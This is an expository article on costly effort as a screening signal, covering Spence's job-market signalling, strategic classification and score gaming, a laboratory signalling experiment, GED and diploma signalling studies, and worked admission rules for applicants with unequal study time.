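# Costly effort as a screening signal: when it makes scores informative and when it makes them harder to interpret

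## How skill and effort combine in a score

In the economics of selection, costly effort is the time, work or trouble that people put into looking good to an institution that has to choose among them. A university cannot observe aptitude directly, a bank cannot observe whether a borrower will repay, and an aid office often cannot observe need, so they rely on exam marks, credit files and completed forms. Applicants know this, so they revise for the exam, or open another credit line because they have heard that it helps. The resulting marks, files and forms partly reflect what the applicants are like and partly how hard they tried.

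Whether the mixture of skill and effort in a score is a problem depends on how the score is produced. Sometimes people can't show any skill without working, so effort makes selection possible. In other cases the score would have measured skill well if nobody had tried to raise it, and effort only makes it harder to interpret.

### An audition

Suppose a music school has one free place and two pianists want it. The school is the *principal*, the party that selects or allocates, as an employer, a lender or an aid agency does in other settings. The pianists are *agents*, the people the principal judges. Each pianist knows things the school does not, such as how gifted they are, how many evenings they have free, and whether they have a friend who is good at sound editing. Economists call this private knowledge the agent's *type*. *Effort* is whatever the agent chooses to put in at some sacrifice,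 here mostly hours at the keyboard. The *score* is the observable result on which the school bases its decision, here the jury's mark.

A type can have several parts, but it does not include everything about a person. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (Qian and Yu, 2026) describes job applicants by three traits: quality that the employer can see from credentials and work history, quality that it cannot see, and a knack for producing good-looking application material. Only the last two are private, so only they belong to the type.

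A score is *informative* if seeing it changes a reasonable estimate of the quality the principal cares about. If the jury gave every pianist seven out of ten, the school would learn nothing from the scores.

The school also needs a rule that turns marks into decisions. A *threshold rule* accepts everyone at or above a cut-off and nobody below it. A *lottery rule* gives applicants with certain marks a chance of acceptance between 0 and 1, so a pianist with a middling mark might have a one-in-three chance of getting in.

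### Necessary effort

Suppose the school sets a difficult piece that nobody can play unprepared. The simplest way to write the mark is as a product:

q = s × e

where q is the mark, s is skill and e is effort. Beyhaghi, Camara and colleagues (2023), in *Screening with Disadvantaged Agents*, use this score to model school admission. Give one pianist a skill of 1 and the other a skill of 2. If neither practises, both score 0 and the school cannot tell them apart. If both put in an effort of 0.5, they score 0.5 and 1, and the gap in skill shows. This is *necessary effort*: without it even a highly skilled agent gets a low score.

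Turned round, the formula gives the price of a mark. To reach q, an agent with skill s has to spend q/s. A mark of 1 therefore costs the less skilled pianist 1 and the more skilled pianist 0.5. Beyhaghi and colleagues measure effort on the same scale as the prize and set the value of a place at 1. If the school's rule gives a mark of q a chance y(q) of admission, an agent who goes for that mark ends up with

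y(q) − q/s

and nobody gains by going for a mark at which this comes out negative.

Effort can be limited by circumstances as well as willingness. A pianist with a job and small children may have only so many hours to practise, however much they want the place. An agent's *effort budget* is the most effort they can spend, whatever the reward. With a budget of b, the highest mark they can get is s × b. A pianist with skill 2 and a budget of 0.25 can get at most 0.5, the same mark that a pianist with skill 1 gets from an effort of 0.5. In *Effort Matters in Score-Based Admissions* (2026), a model of standardised testing, the student's budget is wealth, which has to cover both preparation and any retake.

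### Inflated scores

Now suppose the school asks for a recording instead. A pianist who sits down and plays as usual produces something that reflects their ordinary level, and editing then lifts it:

x = natural level + added effort

Two pianists with natural levels of 1 and 2 get marks of 1 and 2 if neither edits their recording, so the school can tell who is stronger. If the weaker pianist puts in one unit of editing and the stronger one does none, both get a 2 and the school has to guess. If both put in one unit, the marks are 2 and 3. The school can again tell who is stronger, but the pianists have put in two units of effort between them to give it the same information it would have had from the unedited recordings.

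Effort that raises a score without raising the quality the score should measure is *gaming*. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, note that gaming need not be dishonest or against the rules. In their example, a school notices that the number of books in a household predicts a child's results well, and starts using that number in admissions. Parents who hear of this can fill an attic with books that nobody will read. Going from 50 books to 100 costs them only the price of the extra 50.

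An agent's *gaming ability* is how easily they can raise a score in this way, and it may have nothing to do with skill. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) give each agent a gaming ability and a separate "natural action", the level the agent would show if nothing depended on it. For a website trying to climb the search rankings, the natural action is its real relevance to the query, and gaming ability is its owner's expertise in search engine optimisation, or the money available for it.

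Practising the set piece also meets the definition of gaming, since it raises the mark without changing s, and neither formula lets effort improve the agent. But if nobody made any effort, the school would see two zeros on the set piece, whereas under the other formula it would see the true values of s. The word "gaming" is best kept for effort spent on a score that would have been informative without it.

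Beyhaghi and colleagues contrast their model with those in strategic classification, the branch of computer science that studies decision rules whose subjects can change their own data in response. That field has mostly dealt with inflated scores. In most of its models, they say, agents use costly effort to obscure their type, which makes scores less informative. In their own model, scores are informative only when agents exert costly effort.

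It can be hard to tell whether effort adds to skill or multiplies it in a real score. Frankel and Kartik give the college entrance test as an example of an inflated score, in which studying to the test adds points to those a student earns through aptitude or general preparation. Beyhaghi and colleagues also have tests in mind, but they multiply skill by effort because a gifted student who does no work will do badly. Both descriptions are plausible, and the same exam could fit one for the first fifty hours of study and the other for the next two hundred. How to interpret the score also depends on what the principal wants. Frankel and Kartik note that a college might value the ability to study for a test because it could help in later courses, in which case some of what looks like gaming is part of the quality the college is looking for.

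Neither formula here includes luck. On a noisy exam, the same student gets different marks on different days, which makes it even harder to infer skill from the mark.

### When a higher score costs the better agent less

For effort to sort people, it has to come cheaper to the ones the principal wants. The usual way to make this precise is the *single-crossing condition*: a higher score always costs the better type less extra effort than it costs the worse type. With the cost q/s, take any two marks, a lower q and a higher q′, and two skills, s(low) and s(high). The condition is then

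(q′ − q) / s(high) < (q′ − q) / s(low)

which holds whenever s(high) is larger than s(low). Going from a mark of 1 to a mark of 2 costs the pianist with skill 2 an extra 0.5 and the pianist with skill 1 an extra 1.

The name "single crossing" comes from a graph with the mark on the horizontal axis and the chance of admission on the vertical axis. For each pianist, a line connects the combinations that leave them exactly as well off as staying at home. With the cost q/s, this line starts at the origin and has slope 1/s. It is steeper for the less skilled pianist, who needs a bigger improvement in their chances to make the same extra mark worthwhile. Lines that start elsewhere have the same slopes, so any line for one pianist crosses any line for the other at most once.

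Whether the scores reveal skill depends on where the school sets the bar. Suppose a place is worth 1 and the bar is 1.5. Reaching it costs the more skilled pianist 0.75 in effort, so they practise and gain a place. It would cost the less skilled pianist 1.5, so they do not practise and score 0. Economists call this a *separating* outcome, because different types choose different scores. If the bar is 0.8 instead, the costs are 0.4 and 0.8. Both pianists find the place worth the work and score 0.8, so the school cannot tell them apart, which is a *pooling* outcome. The single-crossing condition holds in both cases, so it makes separation possible but does not guarantee it. An effort budget can also prevent separation, by keeping the more skilled pianist from a score they could otherwise reach at low cost.

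Inflated scores can satisfy the condition too. In Frankel and Kartik's model, the cost of a boost rises with its square, so each further point costs more than the last. In the simplest version, the cost is half the square of the boost. Going from 2 to 3 costs 0.5 for a pianist with a natural level of 2. For a pianist with a natural level of 1, reaching 2 already costs 0.5, and going on to 3 costs another 1.5. The extra point costs the stronger pianist less, so the condition holds. Frankel and Kartik point out that in such a case manipulation need not deprive the principal of any information, since there is an outcome in which every type picks a different score. The condition can fail when agents also differ in gaming ability, because a weaker pianist with very good software may find the extra point less costly than a stronger one without it.

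### Who moves first

It also matters who moves first. *Sorting Out the Differences Between Signaling and Screening Models* (Stiglitz and Weiss, 1990) defines signalling as the case where the informed side moves first, and screening as the case where the uninformed side does. A pianist who enters competitions and collects prizes before any school has asked for them is signalling. If the school first announces the set piece and the pass mark, and pianists then decide how much to practise, the school is screening. Both ideas are older than these definitions. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) credited signalling to Michael Spence, in whose model workers acquire schooling to show employers their ability, and screening to Joseph Stiglitz, in whose model uninformed parties offer a menu of contracts and learn from what people choose.

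A principal benefits from moving first only if agents believe it will keep to its rule. Suppose the music school announces that recordings will count for very little this year. Few pianists edit their recordings, so the recordings become an excellent guide to talent. The school would then choose better this year by breaking its promise and giving them more weight. *Commitment* is the ability to fix a rule in advance and keep to it even when another rule later looks better.

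Not every principal can commit to a scoring rule. Frankel and Kartik observe that when many banks compete, a bank that uses credit data less than it could puts itself at a disadvantage, so the market may settle on whatever rule is best after the fact. Commitment also requires some openness, since agents cannot respond to a rule they know nothing about. Many institutions instead keep their scoring rules secret to discourage gaming. Hardt and colleagues doubt that this works for long, because rules leak and outsiders can often reconstruct them from the decisions.

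### Accuracy, effort and who pays

For every score of this sort, we can ask how accurate the selection is, how much effort people spend on it, and who bears that effort.

Accuracy can be measured in different ways. Hardt and colleagues count the share of people the rule sorts correctly. Frankel and Kartik use the squared distance between what each agent receives and what their natural level warrants, so large errors count disproportionately more than small ones. In Beyhaghi and colleagues' model, the school's gain from each admission is the student's skill minus a required level, so admitting a student far below that level is a worse mistake than admitting one just below it.

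Researchers differ over whether to count the effort applicants spend. In Frankel and Kartik's model, the principal cares only about accuracy. Qian and Yu subtract the applicants' effort from the value of the people hired. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) proposes a separate measure, the *social burden*, which is the least effort that would get a qualified person accepted, averaged over all qualified people, including those who decide not to try. If the school regards only the pianist with skill 2 as qualified, a bar of 1.5 on the set piece has a social burden of 0.75. A bar of 0.8 has a burden of 0.4, although the two pianists together spend 1.2, because the measure leaves out the effort of unqualified people.

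That inclusion matters when we ask who bears the burden. Add a third pianist, also with skill 2, whose budget is 0.5. The bar of 1.5 requires 0.75, so this pianist doesn't practise or audition. Counting only the hours practised would miss the burden on this pianist, who loses the chance of a place. Milli and colleagues therefore ask separately how the burden falls on different groups, and whether it falls hardest on people who were already at a disadvantage.

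Some screening methods burden people unevenly on purpose. An *ordeal* is a hurdle, such as a queue, a journey or a long form, that an agency imposes so that only some people will claim a benefit. As Qian and Yu summarise the argument, ordeals can improve targeting when they are harder on the people the benefit is not meant for. This is the single-crossing condition with need in place of skill. But a queue that moves only during working hours may be hardest on someone who needs the benefit and cannot leave a shift.

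## Schooling as a signal to employers

An employer usually does not know how productive a new hire will be, and may need months to find out. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, compares hiring to buying a lottery ticket. The employer offers a wage based on how earlier hires with similar characteristics performed. Spence calls the characteristics that applicants cannot change, such as age, "indices", and those they can change at a cost "signals". His main example of a signal is schooling. He argued that people with more schooling could earn more even if it taught them nothing useful to an employer.

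### Two kinds of worker

Suppose some workers produce 1 and the rest produce 2, whoever employs them. Workers know which group they are in, but employers do not. Anyone can get any amount of schooling, y, which adds nothing to output. Schooling costs a less productive worker y and a more productive one y/2, including time and tedium as well as fees. These are the same costs as for the two pianists with skills 1 and 2, so the single-crossing condition holds. The pianists competed for a place of fixed value, whereas the reward for schooling is a higher wage, and the size of the increase depends on what employers believe about people who went to school.

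Let employers believe that anyone with schooling of at least y* produces 2 and that anyone with less produces 1. They pay what they expect to get, so the wage is 2 at or above y* and 1 below it. Nobody will then choose an amount between 0 and y*, which would cost something and bring no raise, and nobody will go beyond y* for the same reason. Each worker has two options:

| | No schooling | Schooling of y* |
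|---|---|---|
| Less productive worker ends up with | 1 | 2 − y* |
| More productive worker ends up with | 1 | 2 − y*/2 |

The employers' belief is correct only if the less productive stay out and the more productive go to school. The less productive stay out if

1 ≥ 2 − y*, which means y* ≥ 1

and the more productive go if

2 − y*/2 ≥ 1, which means y* ≤ 2.

So any standard between 1 and 2 separates the two types. At 1.5, for example, schooling would leave a less productive worker with 0.5 instead of 1, and a more productive worker with 1.25 instead of 1. Employers who hire on this basis find that their schooled recruits produce 2 and the others 1. They have no reason to change their beliefs, so the next group of workers faces the same wages. Spence calls such beliefs self-confirming and defines an equilibrium as a set of beliefs that leads to hiring results consistent with it.

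At a standard of exactly 1 or 2, one group is indifferent between meeting it and getting no schooling, and Spence leaves both end points out. If we assume an indifferent worker gets no schooling, y* = 1 works too, and it is the least wasteful standard. Schooling of 1 costs the more productive worker 0.5 and leaves 1.5 of the wage of 2. At a standard of 1.8, the same worker keeps 1.1. Employers sort people perfectly in both cases, so the extra 0.8 of schooling gives them no more information.

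### Compared with a single wage

If employers took no notice of schooling, they would pay everyone the average output. Call the share of less productive workers p. The average is then 2 − p, and since nobody would have a reason to go to school, everyone would keep the whole wage. The less productive always prefer this, because signalling leaves them with 1. The more productive prefer signalling only if

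2 − y*/2 > 2 − p, which means y* < 2p.

Since y* cannot be lower than 1, this requires p to be above one half.

| Share of less productive workers | Single wage for all | More productive, with signalling at y* = 1 | Less productive, with signalling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 80% | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1 |

When fewer than half the workers are of low productivity, signalling leaves everyone worse off, including those who go to school, even if employers require only the least schooling that separates the two groups. Able workers still go because employers treat the unschooled as unproductive, so an able worker without schooling would earn 1 instead of 1.8. Spence notes that a coalition of workers might gain by breaking the arrangement, but no individual can.

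When the more productive workers are a minority, schooling leaves them better off and the others worse off. In a group of 100, the 20 more productive workers gain 0.3 each, or 6 in total, and the other 80 lose 0.2 each, or 16 in total. The net loss of 10 is the cost of the schooling, which produced nothing.

Joseph Stiglitz made a similar point in 1975, in *The Theory of "Screening," Education, and the Distribution of Income*. In his simplest case, a test identifies ability perfectly and costs everyone the same, so less productive workers never take it. Suppose the test costs 0.7, and half the workers produce 2 while the other half produce 1. If all the other able workers take the test, employers pay untested workers 1, so an able worker does better to take it and keep 1.3. If nobody takes it, untested workers earn 1.5, so an able worker does better to skip it. Either situation can persist.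 When the able workers do take the test, each one gains 0.3, but society loses 0.7 per test because output is the same with or without it.

An obvious objection is that it helps to know who is good at what. Spence calls the objection well founded, and Stiglitz also considers cases in which better information puts people into jobs that suit them. Suppose instead that two workers in ten are able, and that there is also a specialised job in which the able produce 4 and the others nothing. Employers who cannot tell people apart will keep everyone in ordinary work, where average output is 1.2, because in the specialised job it would be 0.8. With signalling, the able take the specialised job at a wage of 4. The schooling standard has to rise to 3 to keep the others from imitating them, which costs each able worker 1.5. Output per able worker rises by 2, so society is 0.5 better off for each of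 them. Each able worker gains 1.3, because their wage minus the cost of schooling is 2.5, compared with the 1.2 they earned before. Signalling can therefore be worth having, but the people who do it still gain more than society does, and they decide based on their own gain. Spence says that whether it beats the alternatives depends on what other ways of sorting people are realistically available.

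### Which outcome to expect

Spence's model doesn't predict much, because it allows any schooling standard from 1 to 2 and also allows an outcome in which nobody gets schooling. Suppose half the workers are able, and employers believe that a worker with no schooling is average, worth 1.5, while anyone with schooling of 1.2 or more is certainly able. Schooling would leave an able worker with 1.4 after its cost, so nobody gets any, and employers never meet a schooled applicant who could show whether their belief is right. If employers had valued unschooled workers at 1 instead of 1.5, the same standard would have separated the two groups perfectly.

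Everyone may also end up going to school for no purpose. Suppose employers believe that people with schooling below 0.4 produce 1 and that everyone else produces the average, 1.5, and pay them accordingly. After the cost of schooling, a less productive worker who goes to school keeps 1.1 and a more productive one keeps 1.3. Both amounts are more than the 1 they would earn without schooling, so everyone goes. Spence points out that this pooling outcome doesn't require schooling to be easier for more productive workers. A job requirement can therefore be stable and common even though employers learn nothing from it about the people who meet it.

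He also shows that two groups with identical abilities and costs can face different schooling standards if employers can tell the groups apart. In his example, the standard is 1.1 for men and 1.9 for women, so after the cost of schooling an able man is left with 1.45 and an able woman with 1.05. This happens even though no employer is prejudiced. Employers judge applicants by the record of earlier workers of the same sex, and the workers they hire match their expectations.

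In a later survey, Spence listed the choice of equilibrium concept as one of the subject's main areas of work. Two of the best-known proposals pick the least costly separating outcome, y* = 1.

John Riley's 1979 argument relies on competition between employers. Suppose the schooling standard is 1.8, so that able workers keep 1.1. One employer could offer 1.9 to anyone with schooling of 1.2. Able workers would accept because they would keep 1.3, while less productive workers would keep only 0.7 and stay away. The employer profits by paying 1.9 for an output of 2, so rivals have to follow, and the standard falls until it reaches 1. It stops there because less productive workers would also find school worthwhile at any lower standard.

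The case is harder when everybody would prefer a single wage. With 20% less productive workers and a standard of 1, an employer could drop the schooling requirement, offer everyone 1.7, and attract the whole workforce, whose average output is 1.8. But a rival could then offer 1.9 for schooling of 0.3. Able workers would leave for the rival, because they would keep 1.75 after the cost of schooling. Less productive workers would keep only 1.6, so they would stay, and the first employer would be paying 1.7 to people who produce 1. Riley calls a set of offers stable if anyone who tries to improve on it risks a response like this that turns their profit into a loss. The offers with y* = 1 are stable in this sense.

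In 1987, In-Koo Cho and David Kreps proposed a different test, the intuitive criterion, for what an employer should conclude from an unexpected amount of schooling. Suppose the standard is again 1.8 and an applicant has 1.2. A less productive person could not gain from this choice even at the top wage, since 2 − 1.2 is 0.8 and they could get 1 with no schooling. An able person could gain, since 2 − 0.6 is 1.4 and meeting the standard would leave them with 1.1. So the employer should conclude that the applicant is able and pay 2. Able workers who expect this will stop at 1.2, and the standard of 1.8 will no longer hold. The same reasoning rules out every standard above 1.

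The criterion also rules out the single wage. Suppose only 2% of workers are less productive, so that everyone earns 1.98 without going to school. An applicant with schooling of 0.03 must be able, because a less productive one would end up with 1.97 at best. The single wage therefore fails the criterion, and the market should move to an outcome where the able end up with 1.5. It is hard to believe that employers would give up such a good arrangement over 2% of applicants. With three or more types of worker, the criterion does not always lead to one outcome, and other theorists have added stronger conditions.

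### Signalling in the laboratory

Kübler, Müller and Normann (2008), in *Job-market signaling and screening*, had 126 people at Royal Holloway, University of London, play a version of Spence's game for money. In each round, a computer gave a worker an ability of 10 or 50, with equal chances. The worker then chose whether to buy schooling, which cost 45 points for a worker with ability 10 and 9 points for one with ability 50. Two or three employers saw the choice and made wage offers. The highest bidder hired the worker and earned the worker's ability in points, minus the wage. Each session ran for 48 rounds, with new partners each time, and players took turns as workers and employers.

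The game has one pooling equilibrium, in which no one gets schooling and everyone earns 30, and one separating equilibrium, in which able workers get schooling and earn 50 while the less able go without and earn 10. Able workers keep 41 after the cost of schooling, so the average payoff in the separating equilibrium is 25.5. A worker who didn't yet know their ability would therefore prefer the pooling equilibrium. Only the separating equilibrium passes Cho and Kreps's test. Kübler and colleagues also ran a screening version, in which employers first announced a wage with schooling and a wage without, and the worker then chose. The separating equilibrium is the only one in that version.

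These are the averages for the last block of rounds, when the players had most experience:

| Version | Able workers who bought schooling | Less able workers who did | Wage without schooling | Wage with schooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signalling, two employers | 65% | 0% | 13.6 | 29.4 |
| Signalling, three employers | 83% | 8% | 19.8 | 40.9 |
| Screening, two employers | 92% | 15% | 22.3 | 41.3 |
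| Screening, three employers | 62% | 0% | 27.3 | 43.0 |
| Predicted if types separate | 100% | 0% | 10 | 50 |

Schooling worked as a signal. In the first rounds, the extra pay for schooling did not cover the 9 points it cost an able worker, but it grew as employers learned what the choice meant, and by the end it was between 15 and 21 points. Wages never reached the predicted levels, though, and many able workers went without schooling. Kübler and colleagues suggest that the early rounds had a lasting effect because some able workers found that schooling had not paid and stopped buying it, which gave employers a reason to pay unschooled workers more than 10 points.

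They also sorted the individual results into separating, pooling and other outcomes, by schooling and earnings together. By this fairly generous count, 43% and 39% of screening outcomes in the last block were separating, against 53% and 54% for signalling, even though theory allows only separation under screening. Much of that gap arose because employers in the screening version bid more for unschooled workers, and a less able worker who skipped school but earned 20 points or more counted as pooling. The order of moves had no significant effect on how many workers bought schooling.

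The experiment only partly helps settle the dispute about selection. People moved away from the pooling outcome, as Cho and Kreps would predict, even though it was better on average. But schooling was all or nothing, so the players could not drift from a wasteful standard to a less wasteful one. Employers also saw schooling without error, whereas a real exam mark includes luck. Kübler and colleagues quote an earlier conclusion, from 1997 experiments by Cooper and others, that laboratory work had raised "serious doubts about the validity of equilibrium refinements", the family of rules that includes the intuitive criterion.

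### If schooling also teaches

In Spence's model, education can be a signal to employers even if it also teaches skills that are useful at work. But he says that if education is too productive relative to its cost, everyone will get a lot of it and it may stop working as a signal.

If each unit of schooling raises every worker's output by t, an able worker with schooling y* produces, and earns, 2 + t × y*. This makes imitation more attractive to less productive workers, so the schooling needed to deter them rises from 1 to 1/(1 − t), or 1.33 when t = 0.25. That much schooling costs the able worker 0.67 and adds 0.33 to output, which leaves 1.67, compared with 1.5 when school taught nothing. Able workers spend longer at school, but its net cost to them falls from 0.5 to 0.33. A single wage with no schooling now beats signalling for everyone only if fewer than a third of workers are less productive.

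When t is between 0.5 and 1, schooling is worth its cost for able workers, for whom a unit costs 0.5, but not for the others, for whom it costs 1. If courses are long enough, able workers will study for what they learn, and employers can tell the groups apart at no extra cost. When t is above 1, schooling is worth its cost for everyone, so all workers take the longest course available. Employers then go back to paying everyone the average, which is higher because the workforce is better trained.

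Graduates' higher pay could therefore come from what school taught them, from signalling, or from both, and the balance matters for policy. If school mostly teaches skills, society gains what graduates gain in pay, whereas if it mostly sorts people, subsidising more years of school may only raise the standard that employers expect.

### What a certificate is worth

One way to separate schooling's value as a signal from the value of what it teaches is to compare people who know the same things but hold different credentials. Tyler, Murnane and Willett (2000), in *Estimating the Labor Market Signaling Value of the GED*, found such people among American school dropouts, who can earn a high school equivalency certificate by passing the GED's five tests. The GED fits Spence's model rather well because weaker candidates presumably found it harder to prepare for and sit through nearly eight hours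 of school-like tests. That effort was a bigger obstacle than the fee, which was at most around $50 in the 1990s.

Each state could set its own pass mark for the GED. In 1990 a candidate who averaged 45 but scored 37 on the weakest test got a certificate in Arizona or Virginia but not in New York or Florida. Tyler and colleagues compared the 1995 earnings of young people with scores like these. Among white dropouts, those in states where they passed earned $9,628 on average, and those in states where they failed earned $7,849. Part of this $1,779 gap could reflect other differences between the states, so the researchers subtracted the $305 gap among people with higher scores, who passed in every state. This gave an estimated value of $1,473 for the certificate. A comparison using the states with the lowest pass marks gave $1,531. A third gave $907, but its comparison group included people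 who passed later, which lowers the estimate. The three estimates correspond to earnings gains of 10% to 19%.

For minority dropouts, they found no significant effect in any of the three comparisons. One explanation they raise is that employers may read a certificate earned in prison differently. In Florida in 1995, about 17% of young minority men who earned the certificate did so in prison, compared with 4% of young white men.

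The effect for white dropouts also took time to appear. In the comparison that gave $1,473, certificate holders earned less than the others for the first two years. This does not fit well with the simplest signalling account, in which a certificate should help most at the start, when employers know least about workers. Signalling might still explain the delay if the certificate mainly helps people get jobs that train them.

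Effort also complicates the estimates. Where a low score is enough to pass, some able candidates may do just enough to get it, so that people with passing scores are better workers than their marks suggest. The number of candidates with these scores is consistent with this. In the states where the scores earned a certificate, 653 of 18,332 candidates had them, compared with the 202 expected from the share in the stricter states. Tyler and colleagues recalculated the $1,473 estimate on the assumption that the extra candidates had higher skills than their scores showed. It fell to $1,166 under a moderate assumption and to $612 under a severe one, with margins of error so wide that neither figure differs reliably from zero. The other two estimates changed much less.

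Clark and Martorell (2014), in *The Signaling Value of a High School Diploma*, made a sharper comparison, between pupils who barely passed and barely failed the exit exam that some states require for a high-school diploma. These pupils are nearly identical except that one group gets the diploma, so any jump in earnings at the pass mark must be due to the diploma itself. Clark and Martorell found little evidence of one. In the 2010 version of the study, which has the same title, Martorell and Clark (2010) used earnings records from Florida and Texas. They could reject a gain of 8% in each state, and anything above 5% or 6% with the two states combined. That leaves room for a worthwhile gain, but not for the gaps that earlier studies had attributed to the diploma.

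The disagreement with Tyler and colleagues is partly due to imprecision. The standard error on the $1,473 is $678, so the 95% range is about $140 to $2,800, or very roughly 2% to 36% of what the uncertified group earned. The lower end of that range is compatible with Martorell and Clark's results, although the $1,531 estimate is harder to reconcile with them. The designs also differ. People on either side of a pass mark within one state face the same employers and rules, while a comparison across states relies on the assumptions that state differences affect low and high scorers equally and that a lower pass mark does not change who ends up with a given score.

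A GED and a high school diploma may also differ in how much they add to what an employer already knows. A GED distinguishes its holder from other dropouts, about whom an employer may know little else. A pupil who narrowly fails an exit exam has usually stayed at school to the end and can show this on an application, so a diploma would hardly change the employer's estimate of that applicant.

Later work on the GED makes the large effect look doubtful, or at least unusual. Lofstrom and Tyler (2008), in *Modeling the signaling value of the GED*, compared Texans who earned the certificate before the state raised its pass mark in 1997 with Texans who got the same scores afterwards and failed. They found no positive effect on earnings. They suspect that the Texas pass mark had been so low for so long that the certificate no longer impressed employers, as Spence's model would predict for a standard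 easy enough for nearly everyone to meet. Heckman, Humphries and Mader (2010), in *The GED*, reviewed the literature and concluded that the certificate has minimal value in the labour market.

All of these studies measure the value of a credential to people who barely earn or barely miss it. They provide much less evidence about the value of years of schooling as a signal, because pupils just above and just below an exit-exam pass mark have spent the same time in school. If employers infer ability from years of schooling, both groups benefit equally, so the comparison cannot detect the benefit.

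In 1986, Kevin Lang and David Kropp used compulsory attendance laws to test whether years of schooling act as a signal. If school only teaches, a law that makes the weakest pupils stay another year should change only how long those pupils stay. If employers also use years of schooling to judge ability, slightly stronger pupils will need to stay longer too, to distinguish themselves from the weakest. Lang and Kropp found that enrolment rose at ages the laws did not directly affect, as signalling predicts. However, the states that passed such laws may have been places where people were coming to value school more anyway.

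## School admission when applicants have unequal time to study

In Spence's model of the job market, workers can get as much schooling as they think worthwhile. Applicants to a selective school often can't study as much as they would like, because they spend their evenings working or looking after a younger brother. As with the pianists, a gifted pupil with little time to study can get the same score as an average pupil with a lot of it.

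Beyhaghi and colleagues model this problem in school admission. As with the set piece, the score is skill times effort, applicants weigh their chance of a place, which is worth 1 to them, against the effort it takes, and the school gains each admitted applicant's skill minus a required level. The school commits to its admission rule in advance. It knows how common each combination of skill and effort budget is, but not which applicant has which combination.

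Suppose there are four equally common types of applicant, and the school requires a skill of 1.5. Strong applicants have a skill of 2 and weak ones 1.1. Half of each group are busy, with a budget of 0.5, and the other half have more time, with a budget of 1.

| Applicant | Skill | Effort budget | Highest possible score | Effort needed to score 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, with time | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
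| Strong, busy | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Weak, with time | 1.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.91 |
| Weak, busy | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.55 | out of reach |

The school gains 0.5 from each strong applicant it admits and loses 0.4 from each weak one. If it could see skill directly, it would admit all the strong applicants and no others, for an average gain of 0.25 per applicant, the most any rule can achieve.

### Why a single cut-off fails

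If all applicants had the same budget b, the school could do as well with a score cut-off as by seeing skill directly. It would set the cut-off at 1.5 × b. An applicant with skill s would then need effort of 1.5 × b/s, which fits within the budget exactly when s is at least 1.5. No budget in the model exceeds 1, the value of a place, so anyone who can reach the cut-off also finds it worth reaching. The argument works for any number of skill levels.

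Among applicants with more time, any cut-off above 1.1 and up to 2 admits the strong and rejects the weak. Among busy applicants, the cut-off has to be above 0.55 and no higher than 1. These ranges don't overlap, so the school needs a different cut-off for each group. A single cut-off would work if the ratio between the two time budgets were smaller than the ratio between strong and weak applicants' skills. Strong applicants here are 1.8 times as skilled as weak ones, so a single cut-off would work if the larger budget were 1.5 times the smaller, but it is twice as large.

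The school therefore does best with a cut-off score of 1, which gains it 0.15 per applicant. Both strong types get in, but so do weak applicants with time, who put in effort equivalent to 0.91 for a place worth 1. If the school raises the cut-off just above 1, it loses the busy strong applicants but still admits the weak ones with time, and its gain falls to 0.025. A cut-off above 1.1 excludes all weak applicants but admits only the strong applicants with time, for a gain of 0.125. With a cut-off of 0.55 or lower, everyone gets in and the gain is 0.05.

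### Offering a chance of a place

Suppose the school keeps the bar at 1 but admits those who reach it with probability 0.90. A weak applicant with time would still need effort of 0.91 to reach the bar, which is more than the chance is worth, so they don't try. Strong applicants willingly put in effort of 0.5 for the same chance. The school turns away one strong applicant in ten and gains 0.225 per applicant.

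This works because a lottery and a higher bar deter different applicants. If a score of q earns a chance y of admission, the effort q/s is worth making only for applicants whose skill s is at least q/y, however much time they have. At a score of 1, that minimum is 1 when admission is certain and 1.11 when the chance is 0.90. Raising the bar is harder on applicants with little time, because someone with time budget b can reach q only if their skill is at least q/b. A busy applicant already needs a skill of 2 to reach a score of 1.

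Weak applicants with time to study could score 1.1, which is higher than busy strong applicants can score. Yet the weak applicants have no chance of admission while the busy strong applicants have a 90% chance, which looks odd to an outsider.

The 0.90 lottery is still cruder than it needs to be, because it also turns away some strong applicants with time, who could have proved themselves with a slightly higher score. Beyhaghi and colleagues therefore let the chance of admission rise with the score, so that applicants choose from a menu. In the example, the school can set

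chance of admission = score / 1.1

up to a score of 1.1, where admission becomes certain. This is the weak applicant's break-even line. A score of 0.55 costs a weak applicant 0.5 and earns a chance of 0.5, and every other point on the line also leaves them with exactly nothing. Beyhaghi and colleagues assume that an applicant who is indifferent between several options picks the lowest score, so weak applicants do no work. A school that didn't want to rely on this could lower all the chances by a hair.

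For strong applicants, each extra point of score raises the chance of admission by 0.91 and takes effort equivalent to a 0.5 chance, so they score as high as they can until admission is certain. Those with little time to study reach a score of 1 and a 0.91 chance of admission, while those with more time reach 1.1 and are certain of a place. The school gains about 0.239 per applicant. A simpler rule with two score thresholds does almost as well. It gives a 90% chance of admission for a score of 1 and a certain place for a score of 1.11, which would take a weak applicant more effort than a place is worth.

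Average effort also falls, from about 0.48 under the cut-off at 1 to 0.26. Nearly all of the reduction comes from the weak applicants with time, who had been exerting 0.91 each.

### The best rule in general

Beyhaghi and colleagues' main theorem covers two skill levels and any number of time budgets. It allows more skilled applicants to also have more time, as they would if better-off children had both more tutoring and more free evenings. On a graph of the chance of admission against the score, an optimal rule starts at the origin and follows the low-skill applicant's break-even line, which has slope 1 divided by the low skill. It may jump up once, but otherwise keeps this slope until the chance reaches 1, and then stays flat.

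The theorem also restricts the jump to either a score of zero or the highest score that some type of weak applicant can reach. After a jump, the line must rise until admission is certain at the highest score that some type of strong applicant can reach. The school can therefore find the best rule by calculating its gain from each combination of these two scores. With 20 different budgets, there are at most 420 combinations, plus the rule without a jump.

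In the example, only three of these rules are possible:

| Rule | School's gain | Share admitted | Average effort | Average payoff to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off at 1 | 0.150 | 75% | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| 0.90 chance at 1 | 0.225 | 45% | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Break-even line, no jump | 0.239 | 48% | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Jump at 0, to a chance of 0.09 | 0.232 | 55% | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Jump at 0.55, from 0.50 to 0.59 | 0.191 | 65% | 0.38 | 0.27 |

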